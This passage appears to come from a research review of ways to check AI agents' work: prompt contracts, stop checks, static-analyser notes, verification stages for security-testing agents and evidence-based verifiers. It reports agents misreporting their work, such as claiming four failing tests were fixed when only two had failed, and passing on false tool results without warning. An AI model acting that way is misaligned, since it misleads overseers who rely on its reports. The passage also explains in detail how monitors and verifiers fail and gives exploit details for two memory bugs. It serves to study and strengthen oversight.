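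Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested contracts that were given only as instructions. Two Claude models did ten small programming jobs, such as fixing a bug or updating documentation. Some runs began with an ordinary request, and others with a contract that listed the permitted files, the expected tests and the evidence to include in the report. Hidden tests and other automatic checks assessed the work.

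All 64 runs passed, so the contract made no difference to correctness, but it made a large difference to the reports. The share that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations from 0% to 80%. Reviewers rated the evidence from runs with a contract higher in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Those runs used 13% more tokens (the fragments in which models process text) and took 38% longer.

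The reviewers were also Claude models, and they partly rewarded the presence of the items the contract had requested. Still, the result suggests that agents readily supply evidence when asked. That evidence can be false. One agent in the study reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often misreported their reviews despite a request to explain the scope. A contract in the prompt tells the agent what evidence to provide, but someone still has to check that evidence against a record.

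### Checks that make an agent stop

Some agents have the opposite problem and finish a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and interact with an environment. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 trials but failed to report completion in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around.

Afoud and Wu study a related failure in agents that answer questions by searching. Many agents use a pattern called ReAct, in which a model writes a thought, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats these steps until it decides it is done. The loop has no rule for stopping when the model makes no progress, so the model continues until it reaches an external limit, and the user can't tell why it failed.

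VReAct puts binding checks outside the loop and sets a fixed budget of retries. When the retries run out, the system abstains and reports which stage failed. Every run must therefore end in an accepted answer or an explained refusal, however weak the model is.

They tested part of the design with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The questions came from MuSiQue, a public collection, and each required the agent to link four facts from a set of twenty paragraphs. The agent could search the paragraphs or read one in full. Three kinds of component could be added to the basic loop:

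- *Gates*: deterministic checks on plans and answers. For example, an answer must not be empty or an error message, and the answer to a "who" question must be a person or an organisation.
- *Guards*: limits on the loop. If the agent repeats an action, the program returns the stored result with a warning. It also shortens long results and ends a run after several outputs that it can't parse.
- *Judges*: calls to the same model, which ask whether a plan would answer the question or whether the evidence supports an answer.

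| Version | Correct runs |
|---|---|
| Basic loop | 0 of 10 |
| Basic loop with a planner | 0 of 10 |
| Guards and gates | 8 of 10 |
| Guards, gates and a planner | 1 of 10 |
| Guards, gates, a planner and judges | 4 of 7 |

The ten runs covered five questions, each attempted twice. The model ran at a setting that makes its output repeatable, and with guards and gates, the second attempt matched the first exactly. "Eight of ten" therefore means four of five questions, and five questions are far too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy.

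The test also can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the guards, because every version had both or neither. In half of the runs without them, the agent used all twelve permitted steps and never gave an answer. In the other half, Afoud and Wu removed the step limit, and the agent called the same tool repeatedly until the company hosting the model cut it off. The guard against repeated actions might have prevented this without any check on the answers. Afoud and Wu acknowledge the problem and plan to test gates and guards separately.

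The result is more about stopping than accuracy, because no version gave a wrong final answer. The agents without checks gave no answers, and the others either answered correctly or returned nothing. The result therefore doesn't show whether the gates catch the error that matters most to users, a confident but false answer. Together, the gates and guards turned an endless search into an answer or a refusal with a reason. This is useful in itself, since a program that calls the agent can respond to a refusal by trying another method or asking a person.

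Across all the runs with checks, Afoud and Wu counted nine corrections, eight by gates and one by a judge. They counted a correction whenever a component rejected an answer and then accepted a different one, whether or not the new answer was right. The gates needed no model calls, so their corrections cost almost nothing. The judge corrected an agent that had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer, and the team later wrote a three-line gate to catch the same mistake. They suggest using judges during development to discover recurring errors, then writing gates for those that a program can recognise.

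The planner made things worse, partly because it split a small number of steps among several subtasks. It also produced an error that none of the gates could detect. One question asked for the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, but then chose the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and went on from him to James Cook. Each name was a person, as required, and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved, so every gate passed even though the names did not fit together.

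In informal trials with larger models, agents without checks did stop and give answers. On harder questions, some of these answers were fluent but wrong because the agent had settled on a plausible name partway through. The gates accepted all of these wrong answers, but the judge rejected several because the evidence didn't support them.

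## Vulnerability audits that rely on unreliable analysis notes

Comparing agents' claims with a tool's records is a remedy for misreported work only if the tool is right. When the tool is wrong, a model that relies on it can repeat the error, even when it would have answered correctly without the tool.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of tools that fourteen models were using. On average, the models repeated a plausible falsehood from a web search 68.0% of the time, one from another model's summary 40.1% of the time, and a wrong number from a code-running tool 35.5% of the time. All fourteen could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after receiving altered search results.

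Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they passed on a wrong number. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content from searches or code included a warning to the user.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning on a maths problem contradicted a tool's result, the model followed its own reasoning more than half of the time.

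*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studies a task in which the model can check the tool for itself. The model has to decide whether a piece of code contains a security fault, and it reads notes on that code from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++. It lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading an array entry, and attaches notes to them. An assurance describes a condition that always holds when the program reaches the operation, while an alarm describes something that the function does not guarantee.

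The code came from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes. Each fix provides a vulnerable function and its patched version, and a good auditor should flag the first and clear the second. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs in four separate sets. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

They audited the same functions with different notes:

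- *No notes*: the model saw only the code.
- *True notes*: the model saw all of the analyser's notes, only those about operations that the fix affected, or only those about other operations.
- *False assurances*: for a vulnerable function, Liu and Gao replaced the alarms about the fault with assurances that the missing check existed.
- *False alarms*: for a patched function, they typically added an alarm that the new check was missing.

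One vulnerable function uses a number called pps_id to select an entry in an array. Line 11 rejects numbers that are too large, but not negative ones. If pps_id is −3, the program accesses memory before the start of the array. The patch fixed this by adding a test for negative numbers to line 11.

The false assurance for the vulnerable version reads "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)". But line 12 is "return -1;", which ends the function and checks nothing. An auditor that accepts the note has no reason to check for negative numbers and may well clear the function. Reading line 12 would refute the note, and so would a simple text search, because "pps_id" does not appear on that line.

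### Models check alarms and accept assurances

Showing deepseek-chat true notes on everything the analyser had found raised its accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. The effect of false notes depended on their direction. The table shows how often the model judged a function correctly with true and with false notes about the same operations.

| Functions | True notes | False notes |
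|---|---|---|
| 83 vulnerable functions, with false assurances | 75% | 64% |
| 67 patched functions, with false alarms | 67% | 79% |

False alarms made the model more accurate. When an alarm wrongly flagged an operation as missing a check, the model inspected the operation, found the check, and judged the function safe.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare models on this, because some flag nearly everything. A false alarm can't push such a model much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes move verdicts towards what the notes claim:

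assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model clears 20% of vulnerable functions when given true notes and 35% when given false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.15. If it flags 40% of patched functions when given true notes and 35% when given false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.05, and the asymmetry is 0.20.

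Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The assurance shift averaged +0.11, the alarm shift averaged −0.06, and the mean asymmetry was 0.16. The asymmetry was positive for every model except kimi-k2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes. In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of vulnerable functions found, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

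The answers suggest why. In the first set of samples, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. (Both figures are probably too low, because the keyword search that produced them missed some disputes.) The model was able to refute most false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

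Difficulty still explains part of the gap, because a model can refute a false alarm by finding a check but has to establish that there is no check to refute a false assurance. In 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm for 48 of the patched functions but every false assurance for only 36 of the vulnerable ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that model judges have more trouble noticing a missing step in an argument than a contradiction. The judges caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error to look for.

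Each false assurance replaced a correct warning, so the drop from 75% to 64% combines the effect of losing that warning with any effect of relying on the false note. The paper doesn't separate the two, which weakens the comparison.

### Instructions inside the audit prompt

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how the main ones changed the share of vulnerable functions found when the notes contained false assurances. All rows are for deepseek-chat except the last, which is for Alibaba's qwen-plus.

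| Remedy | Set of samples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the code before relying on a note | First | +11 |
| Treat assurances as claims to verify | First | +18 |
| Treat assurances as claims to verify | Second | +8 |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | Development | +5 |
| Separate check, refuted notes removed | Development | +6 |
| Separate check, refuted notes shown | Development | +13 |
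| Separate check, refuted notes shown | Final test | +12 |
| Separate check, refuted notes shown (qwen-plus) | Final test | +6 |

The quoting instruction told the model to treat every note as unverified and to quote the relevant code before relying on a note. The 11-point gain could be due to chance after correction for the number of remedies tried, and Liu and Gao did not retest the instruction.

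Assurances were reworded as claims to verify, so "holds here" became "to verify: the tool reports". Detection rose from 64% to 82% in the first set, but this large improvement did not replicate in the second. There, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten functions gained and five lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That failure is limited evidence against instructions, because the second test covered only 66 vulnerable functions and included longer functions and other kinds of fault. The rewording may still have a real but smaller effect. Liu and Gao attribute the failure to their selection method, since they chose the best of four remedies using the same functions on which they measured its effect. That very probably inflated the first result.

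Instructions had modest effects in other tasks too. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify suspicious tool results with further tool calls, the share of false results that the models repeated fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for search, but it lowered accuracy by about three points when the results were correct. Training was no more effective. The best of the main training methods reduced the repetition of false search results by at most 4.7 points.

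In the judge-first remedy, the model gives a verdict on the code without notes, then sees the notes and reconsiders. This did little to counter false assurances, but it was the only remedy that made true notes useful. Accuracy rose by five points when the model saw all the true notes.

Two simpler changes did not help against false assurances. The first printed each cited line beside its note, so in the earlier example the model would have seen "return -1;" next to the supposed check. The second deleted all assurances, true and false. Its failure is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the model missed faults because it believed false assurances, since deleting them should then have helped. Perhaps the model also takes a list of operations without warnings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

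### Moving the check into a separate call

The most successful remedy used two calls to a model. The first received the code and a numbered list of notes, and had to label each note as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the line that decided the label. The second call, the audit, received the confirmed notes, the unclear notes with a warning, and a separate list of the refuted notes.

Liu and Gao chose this design on the development set and fixed their hypotheses before running it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, with 23 functions newly detected and six newly missed. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but both changes could be due to chance.

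The remedy doubles the number of model calls. The added call returns only a short list of labels, so it should take less time and money than the audit, but Liu and Gao give no figures for either.

Earlier research also found an advantage in separating the check from the original answer. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked a model for lists, such as politicians born in a given city. The model then wrote questions to test its list, answered them and revised the list. When it wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt, 29% of the names in the revised lists were correct. The figure was 36% when it answered them in a new prompt that left out the original list, probably because it could no longer copy its own mistakes.

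Liu and Gao's checker does see the note it has to check, so their result needs a different explanation. During an audit, a model has to trace data through the whole function and can reach a verdict without examining every note. In the separate call, the model only has to check the notes, and it must label each one. This fits the finding that deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances but often didn't attempt to.

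A fresh session may not be what matters. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents and asked a model to find them. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the new-session score could be due to chance. Liu and Gao did not test keeping everything in one prompt and requiring a label for every note before the verdict.

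They also never tested the reworded assurances and the separate check on the same functions. On new samples, the rewording gained 8 points across 66 functions, and the separate check gained 12 points across 141. The evidence for the separate check is stronger, but these results don't show that it works better than a good instruction.

The auditor also seems to need the refuted notes, since removing them gave about half the gain of showing them marked as contradicted. This is somewhat surprising, because Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that models solved problems less accurately when shown a failed attempt, even one labelled as wrong. But a refuted assurance is more useful than a failed attempt, because learning that nothing checks for a negative pps_id in effect gives the auditor a correct warning about the fault.

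In the final test, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection by only about 6 points compared with true notes, but the separate check raised it by 12. The check probably did more than undo the harm because Liu and Gao built the false notes from the fixes, so refuting a note often pointed straight at the fault. A real analyser's mistakes would not always be so informative.

### What a model checker can miss

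The separate checker is also a language model and makes mistakes. In the trial on the first set, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 2% of true assurances and 45% of true alarms. The auditor would then see nearly half of the correct warnings listed as claims it should not rely on. Checking only the assurances and passing every alarm to the auditor might avoid this, but nobody has tested that version.

The false assurances were also fairly easy to refute, because reading the function was enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a harder case from an Android driver. The code rejects any value above 16 before using it to limit a loop that writes to a 16-entry array. However, the value is a 64-bit number, and the program converts it to 32 bits after the check. A large negative number, −(2³² − 17), passes the check and becomes 17, so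 the loop writes past the end of the array. An assurance that the code checks the value would be true, and a checker could confirm it by quoting the line. The line would be genuine evidence of a check, but it would not support the claim that the code is safe. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review both missed this fault.

Li and colleagues give the final decision to a static analyser instead. A model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code, and the analyser determines whether the error can occur in that program. The system dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules the error out and the program passes a set of checks. They tested the system on 200 warnings, made up of 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Systems that let the same model decide dismissed more false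 alarms and had slightly higher overall accuracy, but they dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs.

This design still depends on the model, because the analyser examines only the small program. If the model leaves out the inputs that trigger a bug, the analyser can correctly find no error in the small program and still miss the bug. The checks look for common mistakes of this kind but can't prove there are none.

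*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that as the model under review improves, its remaining errors become subtler, so even an unrelated checker model catches a smaller share of them. A checker can also screen an auditor's findings instead of its evidence. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested a security-testing agent with and without such a stage.

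## Vulnerability findings with and without a verification stage

Moutesidis tested an agent that probes a running web application and reports the security faults it finds. The study used only practice applications, which contain deliberate faults and which people use for training.

Someone has to investigate each reported fault, or finding, so false findings waste time. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after receiving many poor AI-generated ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. GitHub now requires people who submit AI-assisted findings to validate them first and include a working demonstration, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Reports have since improved,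 but there are many more of them. Reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. Such a large reduction helps maintainers only if it discards few real faults along with the false findings.

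### From finding to verdict

In Moutesidis's system, the agent must attach a captured artifact to each finding, such as a recorded response from the application or a string quoted from it. A genuine artifact may still not support the finding, so a second model, the verifier, compares the two in a separate call, much like the note checker that helped deepseek-chat. Program code then applies the verdict and keeps rejected findings out of the report.

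The code also allows a component called the governor to lower a finding's severity or mark the finding as false, but not to raise a severity. Only the verification stage can restore a severity that the governor has lowered, and it must quote the evidence word for word to do so.

The code controls what the system accepts and records, while a model assesses whether the findings are true. The paper's title could suggest that code decides which findings are true, but Moutesidis rejects that reading.

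### Precision, recall and retention

Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. Recall is the share of known faults that the agent reports. To see what a check costs, one also needs its retention, the share of the agent's true findings that survive the check. (Moutesidis calls this sensitivity.)

In an invented example, an application has 20 faults. An agent proposes ten findings, six of them true, and a check then removes two false findings and one true one.

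| Measure | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Recall | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Retention | – | 5 of 6 (83%) |

A check that only removes findings can't raise recall. It raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the false findings than of the true ones.

### Twenty runs on a practice shop

Moutesidis pre-registered the study, setting out the design, measures and statistical tests in a dated document before the first run. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and tested OWASP Juice Shop, an imitation online shop. It completed ten runs with the verification stage and ten without, in random order, and started each with a fresh copy of the shop and no memory of earlier runs. The prompts for the two versions differed by one sentence, which told the agent that the stage was off.

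| Median per run | With the stage | Without the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed before the report | 2 | 0 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Precision | 0.471 | 0.353 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A primary test compared suppression with and without the verifier, and chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 times in 100,000. But a large difference was close to inevitable, because a system without a verifier has very little that could suppress a finding. The result confirms that the verifier rejects findings but doesn't show whether those rejections are correct.

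Precision is more informative. It was 0.471 with the verification stage, equivalent to 8 true findings out of 17, and 0.353 without it, equivalent to 6 out of 17. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0087), but the two sets of runs overlap. The worst run with the stage scored 0.294, and the best run without it scored 0.476. Even with the stage, more than half of the findings in a typical report were false.

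Suppression may not explain the whole improvement, because the stage may also have changed what the agent submitted. Removing two false findings from a report of 17 with 6 true ones raises precision only to 6 of 15, or 0.40. This calculation is rough, since medians don't combine exactly and the stage suppressed eight or more findings in three of its runs. Twice, the verifier made the agent supply an exact quotation before restoring a finding's severity. The agent could also read the sentence that switched the stage off, and may have worked differently as a result.

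Moutesidis measured recall against a list of 20 known faults, so the medians correspond to five faults with the verification stage and four without. The list counted one fault twice, and every run found that fault. Counting it once makes the medians four and three out of 19. The difference is not significant (p = 0.158), but that doesn't show that the two versions find equally many faults, because Moutesidis had not set a margin within which they would count as equal.

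### What the verifier did and what the rules did

In the first study, Moutesidis switched off the verifier and the rules for handling its verdicts together, which left their separate effects unknown. A second pre-registered study therefore compared four versions of the system: one with neither component, one with only the rules, one with only the verifier, and one with both. Each version ran five times on Juice Shop and five times on VAmPI, a small practice web service, for 40 runs in total. A grader then assessed all 561 candidate findings, including the 34 that the system had rejected, without knowing which ones those were.

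| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings the verifier rejected | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Findings the governor rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Findings that basic screening rejected | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False findings caught | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| True findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| Median precision on Juice Shop | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.500 |

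The verifier accounted for the suppression of false findings. The governor could mark findings as false but never did in 40 runs, and the rules alone removed no false findings. Basic screening, a set of simple text patterns that ran in every version, had very little effect.

Precision was lowest with the rules alone, but with five runs per version this could easily be chance. Moutesidis also found no sign that the verifier and the rules work better together than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.72), though five runs are too few to rule this out. The VAmPI results don't help compare the versions' precision because nearly every finding there was true in all four.

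New runs repeated the first study's comparison of both components with the rules alone. Precision was 0.500 with both components and 0.312 with the rules alone, a difference in the same direction as in the first study.

The rules are still useful because they limit how far an overconfident agent can inflate a fault's severity, merge duplicates, and record each verdict and the policy applied to it. No verifier in this study tried to raise a severity without a quotation, so the rule requiring one never blocked an increase.

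Basic screening, which relies on fixed patterns, also flagged five genuine findings as false because of their wording. Verifiers restored three of them, but a version without a verifier could not restore any.

It makes sense to have a model judge and code enforce the verdict, because deciding whether a recorded response is evidence of a fault takes interpretation and applying the verdict doesn't. However, the study doesn't measure how much enforcement adds, because the system acted on the verifier's rejections even in the version without the rules. Testing enforcement would require a version in which the agent may ignore the verdict. Advice alone would probably work less well, since Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed quotations that a program had labelled unverified.

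Moutesidis suggests that a developer who has the resources for only one of the two components should choose the verifier. The data support this choice for filtering, but a verifier can filter only if some code acts on its verdicts.

### True findings lost

Before the second study, Moutesidis required the full design to show with 95% confidence that it kept at least 90% of the true findings. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few findings the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so the design did not meet the requirement. It would have passed if it had lost no more than three of the 81.

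These rates imply that the full design rejected 19 findings, of which 14 were false and 5 were true, and passed another 48 false ones. The verifier raised the share of true findings from 57% to 61% across both targets. Rejecting 19 findings at random would have removed about eight false ones, so the verifier did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

The filter's balanced accuracy was 0.58, about the same as that of Kumar and colleagues' judges when they couldn't see the source. Balanced accuracy somewhat undervalues a cautious filter, which rejects only the clearest cases and leaves the rest for a person. But this filter wasn't especially cautious, since it rejected one true finding for every three false ones.

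The verifier without the rules did better on this count, rejecting ten false findings and one true one. Moutesidis credits the rules with a small gain in catching false findings, from 17.5% to 22.6%, but the version with both the verifier and the rules also lost four more true findings. The numbers are too small to attribute either difference to the rules.

Median recall was identical in all four versions on both targets, even though the full design discarded five true findings. The list of known faults used to measure recall is incomplete, so discarding a true finding that isn't on it doesn't change recall.

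In other studies, verification discarded anywhere from none to most of the true findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a production codebase whose faults were not yet public. Each model reviewed its own findings in a separate session. Of the 1,232 findings that the models rejected, later review classified 680 as true, but many of these duplicated findings that the same model had kept. After duplicates were removed, the runs had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about 10%. This is close to the loss in Moutesidis's study, but was measured on real code and with many more findings.

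In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used agents to filter warnings from a static analyser on real Java projects. With GPT-5, the agent software OpenHands recognised 93.3% of the false alarms but dismissed two thirds of the true faults. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed no true faults but recognised only 38.7% of the false alarms. The sample had only 50 warnings, and one person labelled nearly all of them, but the difference between the two models is large.

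The best result came from a checker that compared findings with an independent source. In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026), one agent proposed faults in mobile network software and another compared the code with the written specification. The second agent cut the false findings from 62 to 19 without losing any true ones. Running a demonstration of each fault reduced the false findings further, to 12.

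A reported vulnerability can be a false positive even when an agent has successfully demonstrated it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports on agents that found more than 200 supposed faults in about 25 web applications and ran a demonstration of each. People who checked the reports still found many false positives. In one, an agent had shown that one user could reach another user's data, but the application was meant to give both users access.

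Whether the loss is acceptable depends on who reads the report. A volunteer with 70 messages a month may be happy to give up five real findings to avoid 14 false ones, but a bank about to launch a payment system would probably rather read all 19. A report could list rejected findings separately, with the verifier's reasons, so that a person could recover any that were wrongly rejected.

### Who decides what is true

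All the precision and retention figures depend on grades from a language model in the same family as the agent. In the first study, the grader was a fresh session of a Claude model whose exact version Moutesidis did not record, and in the second it was Claude Opus. Moutesidis has prepared the same material for human graders and treats the model's grades as supporting evidence until they have graded it. The same person designed the system, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

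The grader didn't know which version had produced a finding, but hiding labels may not remove a model's preferences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias. Moutesidis's fixed scoring guide may not remove the bias either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found judges preferred models from their own family even when following a rubric.

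The verifier and the grader may make the same mistakes. If both wrongly reject a true finding, the study counts it as a false one correctly removed, so the real loss could be larger than five in 81. A general bias in the grader toward Claude's findings is a less serious risk, because Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the findings in both versions and the bias wouldn't favour either.

Moutesidis's pilot, which came before both studies, shows how much damage a bad grader can do. It compared five versions of the system over three runs each, and the original write-up called the main comparison "clean". Moutesidis then had a language model review the pilot and try to refute the result, and the model found several faults.

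Moutesidis wrote the grading rule, a list of eight keyword tests, after seeing the titles of the findings. Any finding that passed none of the tests counted as false. For example, such a rule might accept "login check missing" because that title appeared in the data, and a run that described the same fault as "sign-in not enforced" would score lower. If one version of the system tends to use the expected wording, the rule will show an improvement that doesn't exist. In 7 of the 15 runs, the governor had treated a finding as real while the keyword rule marked a finding with the identical title as false.

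A later attempt used a model as the grader, but the software gave it only a summary of the evidence for each finding. Findings whose proof was in another field counted as false, so the full system ranked worst of the five versions. When the grader received all the evidence, the full system ranked best, while the grades for the version without a verifier did not change.

The pilot's most impressive result was that all three runs of the full system scored higher than all three runs without the verifier, but this is weak evidence. Six runs can be assigned to two versions, three each, in 20 ways, and in two of these every run of one version scores above every run of the other. Chance alone would therefore separate a given pair of versions this cleanly one time in ten. The pilot's five versions form ten pairs, so chance would produce one such separation on average, and the pilot had exactly one.

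Moutesidis discarded the pilot's estimates and fixed the later studies' measures in advance. This prevents a researcher from fitting the grading rule to the results, but it can't correct a grader that misjudges findings, so the human grading is important.

### Correct rules that combine badly

The pilot exposed real defects in the system, and Moutesidis describes them in unusual detail. In most of them, each rule worked as its developer intended, but two rules together produced a wrong result.

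In one case, the agent proved that it could take over an administrator's account, the most serious kind of fault, but the system rated its severity as moderate. One rule graded the strength of the evidence by reading a text field. The agent had supplied its proof in the system's standard structured form, which the software stored in a different field, so the rule had almost no evidence to grade. The governor then lowered the severity, as it should when evidence is weak.

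The agent noticed the problem and resubmitted the finding with the missing proof. A duplicate check matched the finding's type, address and title to the existing record and kept the old record. The log recorded a skipped duplicate, which looks like normal operation, even though the system had discarded a correction.

Three other defects followed a similar pattern:

- *Passwords in the evidence*: one rule masked login details in a finding's summary, while another attached the full original record, with the details visible.
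- *Memory that stayed on*: a switch stopped the system from saving new memories, but other functions could still read the old ones. A pilot version that was supposed to have no memory could recall every earlier run.
- *Misleading coverage*: the system calculated how much of the target it had tested by counting standard tools against a fixed list of addresses. It reported almost no coverage for runs in which the agent had confirmed real faults by other means.

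In the second study, one of the five true findings that the full design lost was an account takeover. The verifier required an exact quotation of the part of the record that identified the account, but a privacy rule had masked that part, so the verifier rejected the finding.

A developer could find these defects by sending a finding known to be true through the whole system and checking that it reaches the report with its evidence intact and the right severity. Testing each rule separately would not reveal them, because each rule passes its own test. The logs helped Moutesidis trace the defects, but someone had to compare them with what the agent had found, since an entry such as "duplicate skipped" looks normal by itself.

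## Checking agents' work with text search, code and database reads

Moutesidis's verifier might have kept the true account-takeover finding that it rejected if it could have looked at the original, unmasked record itself.

A verifier that can investigate could alter the files it is supposed to inspect, and reading everything an agent did takes a lot of compute. Several systems from 2026 therefore allow the verifier only certain actions, mainly text search, code execution and reads of stored data. EG-VAR's fixed table queries impose similar limits, but on the model that answers the question instead of the one that checks the work.

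### Three criteria from a budget report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a verifier developed at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. SAURON grades an agent's work by marking each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet. It can consult a log of the agent's messages and tool calls, and the final state of the environment, meaning the files and stored values the agent left behind.

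In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but the log contains 51 events. The rubric has 30 criteria, including these three:

| Criterion | Where SAURON looks | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | Stored budget data | $20,000 | Met |
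| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | Saved report and log | $1,147 in the report, $1,832.48 in the account data | Unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Log | The lookup came first | Met |

The saved Amazon total is $685.48 lower than the total in the account data. A search of the report alone would find the saved total but no sign of a problem. The log also contains the account figure, because the agent retrieved it before saving a different one.

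A small model first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence, with up to 12 in a group. It also writes a summary of the task, which can suggest where to look but doesn't count as evidence. For each group, a model called the investigator then chooses among four kinds of operation:

- *Text search*: look for a pattern in the log, the stored data or a file. By default, a search of the log or the stored data returns at most 20 matches.
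- *Log reads*: open one event, view its neighbours, or ask which of two events came first.
- *Reads of stored data*: fetch the value at a given path, or list what changed between the initial and final state.
- *Code*: run Python on a scratch copy of the agent's files. The system stores the code and its output.

No result can exceed 24,000 characters. A group of three criteria has a budget of 50 log searches, 75 log reads and 42 turns.

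### How a claim becomes evidence

The investigator has to submit each piece of evidence for its verdict as a claim, a type and a location. For the house fund, the claim is that the stored goal is $20,000, the type is a match with a stored value, and the location is the path "budget.house_fund.goal". A separate component then fetches the content from that location rather than relying on the investigator's account of what it read. In another example, the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report, but the component rejects the claim because it can't retrieve the cited source.

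Ordinary code checks some claims, including whether a named tool was called, which of two events came first, what value is stored and whether a file exists. For stored free text, it also accepts a value that contains the expected words, so a check for "approved" could accept "not approved".

A model judge checks claims that need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. The judge receives only the claim and the cited content, which keeps the investigator's reasoning from influencing its answer. It has one narrow question to answer, as in the separate model call that Liu and Gao use to check notes.

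The paper's list of program checks doesn't include disagreements between two sources, so the comparison of $1,147 with $1,832.48 seems to depend on model calls too. This is a little odd, since programs are well suited to comparing two numbers.

The last step accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and it attaches a receipt listing those claims. Criteria containing words such as "all" or "every" need evidence about the whole set, but by default SAURON checks this separately only in groups of eight or more criteria.

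### Why an empty search does not prove absence

Under SAURON's rules, a search that finds nothing doesn't count as evidence that something never happened. Suppose a criterion requires that the agent sent no email. Searching the log for "email" could miss one sent with a tool called "send_message", or one that the log didn't record.

The instructions to the investigator allow a program to prove that no recorded tool call used a particular tool, by checking every call. They also say that a missing tool call can't show by itself that a broader kind of behaviour was absent. For example, an agent that never called an email tool could still have sent an email from a script.

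Proving that something is absent requires a complete record, a check that covers all of it, and a description that fits every form the thing could take. Code is often the best tool for this. SAURON's instructions require the investigator to scan every sheet of a financial workbook for error cells, because other sheets may contain errors even if the first has none. A database count can also work if the filter is right, but an exact-match filter like the one in Ren's hurricane query could easily return zero even when relevant records exist.

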